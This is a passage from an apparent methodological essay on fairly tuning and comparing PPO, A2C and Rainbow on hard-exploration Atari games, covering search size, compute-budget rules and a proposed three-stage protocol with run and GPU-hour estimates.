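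The result matters for comparing PPO with A2C because normalising advantages within minibatches is one of the standard differences between them. Tuning both for every game may give PPO a larger lead than using a single configuration. However, the evidence comes only from robots, and sensitivity depends on the environments and on the range of values tried. For example, adding easy games on which every configuration does well could make an algorithm look less sensitive.

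### How large the search should be

A small search can be enough when it is automated. Eimer and colleagues compared automatic tuning tools with the published settings of IDAAC, a strong agent for Procgen whose designers had used 810 tuning runs. One of the tools, DEHB, starts many configurations on short runs and continues only the promising ones. On three Procgen games, it did slightly better than the published settings with both 16 runs (average rank 1.7 against 2.0) and 64 runs (1.0 against 1.3).

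Short tuning runs are risky when the best settings depend on training length, as they do for Rainbow between 100,000 and 10 million steps. In *Quantity vs. Quality*, Hertel, Baldi and Gillen (2020) tuned PPO on two small control tasks and found that stopping weak runs early can harm the search. Repeating each configuration with several seeds did not help them find settings that worked better across seeds. In their tests, using those runs to try new configurations worked better.

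Which algorithm performs best can depend on the size of the tuning search. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) compared optimizers on supervised tasks. On classification tasks, tuning only Adam's learning rate gave better average results in searches of up to 16 configurations, but tuning all of Adam's settings did better on some of the tasks in larger searches. A paper that reports results for a single search size therefore doesn't show whether its ranking holds at other sizes.

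The largest recent study of search size is *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, which used nearly a million GPU hours. It trained 162,864 agents on stored recordings, without any play during training. It tested up to 200 configurations of each of ten algorithms on each of 114 sets of recordings, half of them from Atari games. The study does not include PPO or A2C, which need fresh play, or Rainbow, whose closest relatives in the study are the value-based algorithms BCQ and CQL.

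With published settings, BCQ ranked above the newer IQL on 49 sets of robot and navigation data, but after tuning, IQL ranked higher on both of the study's summary scores. On 25 held-out environments, the study also compared a popular software library's default settings with settings from its own searches. The interquartile mean was 0.47 with the library's defaults and 0.93 with full tuning. It was 0.70 when each setting was the median value among the best tenth of configurations from other environments. Half the gain from tuning was therefore available without any search on the new task, which suggests that better defaults for PPO and Rainbow could also be worth looking for.

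*JumpStart* recommends trying 25 to 50 configurations as a practical compromise. On robot and navigation data, most of the improvement in scores came within that range, but the ranking of the algorithms kept changing with longer searches. On Atari, the ranking settled after 10 to 25 configurations, while the best scores kept rising. The learning rate was the most influential setting for every algorithm on Atari.

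These numbers may not carry over to agents that learn by playing, which choose their own data and can fail by never finding a reward. A trial in *JumpStart* also takes less compute, averaging about six GPU hours compared with 35 for Rainbow. Still, the bell-curve calculation suggests a similar compromise. Going from 5 configurations to 25 adds 0.80 standard deviations, while going from 25 to 50 adds only 0.28.

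### Equal steps, updates, time or money

Even when each algorithm gets an equal tuning search, we still have to decide how much a single run may use. PPO and Rainbow use resources so differently that each rule for making runs equal favours one of them. The table starts from a standard Rainbow run of 50 million steps (200 million frames) and shows how much PPO, with its original Atari settings, would play under each rule. The last row is approximate because the training times, 2.5 hours for PPO from Gallici and colleagues and 35 hours for Rainbow from Clark and colleagues, were measured on different machines.

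| Held equal | Rainbow plays | PPO plays | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | 50 million steps | 50 million steps | Rainbow |
| Gradient updates (12.5 million) | 50 million steps | 1.07 billion steps | PPO |
| Time on one graphics processor (35 hours) | 50 million steps | 700 million steps | PPO |

When every algorithm gets the same number of steps, Rainbow has the advantage because it trains on each step about eight times, while PPO uses each step three times. Equal steps are the right rule when experience is hard to collect, for example on a physical robot. They also make results easy to check, because a step is the same on every computer.

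Giving each algorithm the same number of updates is hard to justify when ranking them, because each PPO update uses eight times as many samples as a Rainbow update, so PPO would process far more data. Counting updates is more useful for explaining a result, such as PPO's low scores on Sonic.

Giving each algorithm equal time suits someone with a fast simulator and a deadline. It favours PPO, which plays many copies of a game at once and learns from larger batches, but the size of the advantage depends on the hardware and the program. A Rainbow run took about ten days in 2017, roughly seven times as long as in the tests of Clark and colleagues. Eimer and colleagues therefore ask for comparable hardware whenever a budget is set in time.

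The cost of training depends on training time when play is simulated, and on the number of steps when play is expensive. A comparison of GPU hours leaves out the CPU cores that run PPO's many copies of the game, which also add to a cloud bill.

If both algorithms get 175 GPU hours for tuning, that is enough for 5 Rainbow runs or 70 PPO runs. With one run per configuration, the best of 5 should be 1.16 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 70 should be 2.38 above it. Giving both algorithms equal GPU hours would therefore favor PPO in tuning as well as in training.

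### A protocol for six hard games

A fair test of PPO, A2C and Rainbow could use Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye, Solaris and Venture from the hard-exploration list, plus Zaxxon, which is hard mainly because it takes long to learn. Freeway and Pitfall! from the same list would add little, because PPO and Rainbow both do well on Freeway and none of the three algorithms has scored above zero on Pitfall!.

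All agents would train for 200 million frames under the same game rules, with sticky actions, all 18 moves and no signal when a life is lost. They would be feedforward and use the three-layer image network, because the residual network needs more compute and helps little on most hard-exploration games. Each algorithm would keep its own way of exploring, with no exploration bonus added.

For each algorithm, the researchers would publish a range for each setting in advance and draw 29 configurations at random from those ranges. The algorithm's published defaults would be the thirtieth configuration.

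| Algorithm | Settings to vary |
|---|---|
| PPO | Learning rate, discount factor, $\lambda$, entropy bonus, clipping limit, passes, minibatch size, copies of the game |
| A2C | Learning rate, discount factor, $\lambda$, entropy bonus, rollout length, copies of the game |
| Rainbow | Learning rate, discount factor, return length, steps between updates, batch size, target-network refresh, Adam's $\epsilon$ |

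The discount factor should be tuned for all three algorithms because it mattered so much for PPO on Montezuma's Revenge. If the best configurations lie at the edge of a range, the researchers should widen that range and repeat the draw for all three algorithms.

The experiment would then have three stages. In the first, the search, every configuration gets one full-length run on each game. One seed per game is enough here because the average over six games rests on six runs. In the second, the five best configurations of each algorithm get three new seeds. In the third, each algorithm's winner gets 20 more new seeds, about the minimum for a confidence interval on a single game.

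| Stage | Configurations per algorithm | Seeds per game | Runs, all three algorithms | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 30 | 1 | 540 | 108 billion |
| Second stage | 5 | 3 | 270 | 54 billion |
| Final test | 1 | 20 | 360 | 72 billion |
| Total | | | 1,170 | 234 billion |

Each algorithm gets 390 runs. A Rainbow run takes 35 hours and a PPO run takes 2.5 hours. Assuming A2C takes as long as PPO, the total is about 15,600 GPU hours, or 41 days on 16 GPUs, and Rainbow would use 87% of that time. The total is less than half of what Obando-Ceron and Castro estimated for the original Rainbow paper.

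The search stage also allows rough comparisons under the other standards without extra runs. The thirtieth configuration shows how the algorithms compare with their default settings, and the average of the other 29 approximates Jordan and colleagues' measure. The researchers could also calculate each algorithm's sensitivity, but with one seed per game the figure would be too high, because the best configuration on each game would often be best by luck. A proper search for each game, with ten seeds per configuration, would need 5,400 runs instead of 540.

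PPO and A2C are settings of one algorithm, so together they get 60 tuning configurations to Rainbow's 30. That is fair for ranking the three as separate algorithms. To compare policy-gradient with value-based learning more broadly, the researchers could repeatedly draw 15 of PPO's configurations and 15 of A2C's, and compare the best of those 30 with the best of Rainbow's 30.

A comparison at roughly equal running time would need a separate search, since settings tuned for 200 million frames may not suit longer runs. PPO and A2C would each play 2 billion frames per run, which takes about 25 hours at the speed given above and is close to the length Burda and colleagues used. Repeating all three stages for these two algorithms would add 780 runs, 1.56 trillion frames and about 19,500 GPU hours, more than doubling the compute required.

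A laboratory with less computing time could cut the search to 15 configurations per algorithm. This would save 270 runs but lower the expected best score of each algorithm by about 0.3 standard deviations. Cutting the final test from 20 seeds to 10 would save another 180 runs, but the error margins on each game would grow by about 40%.
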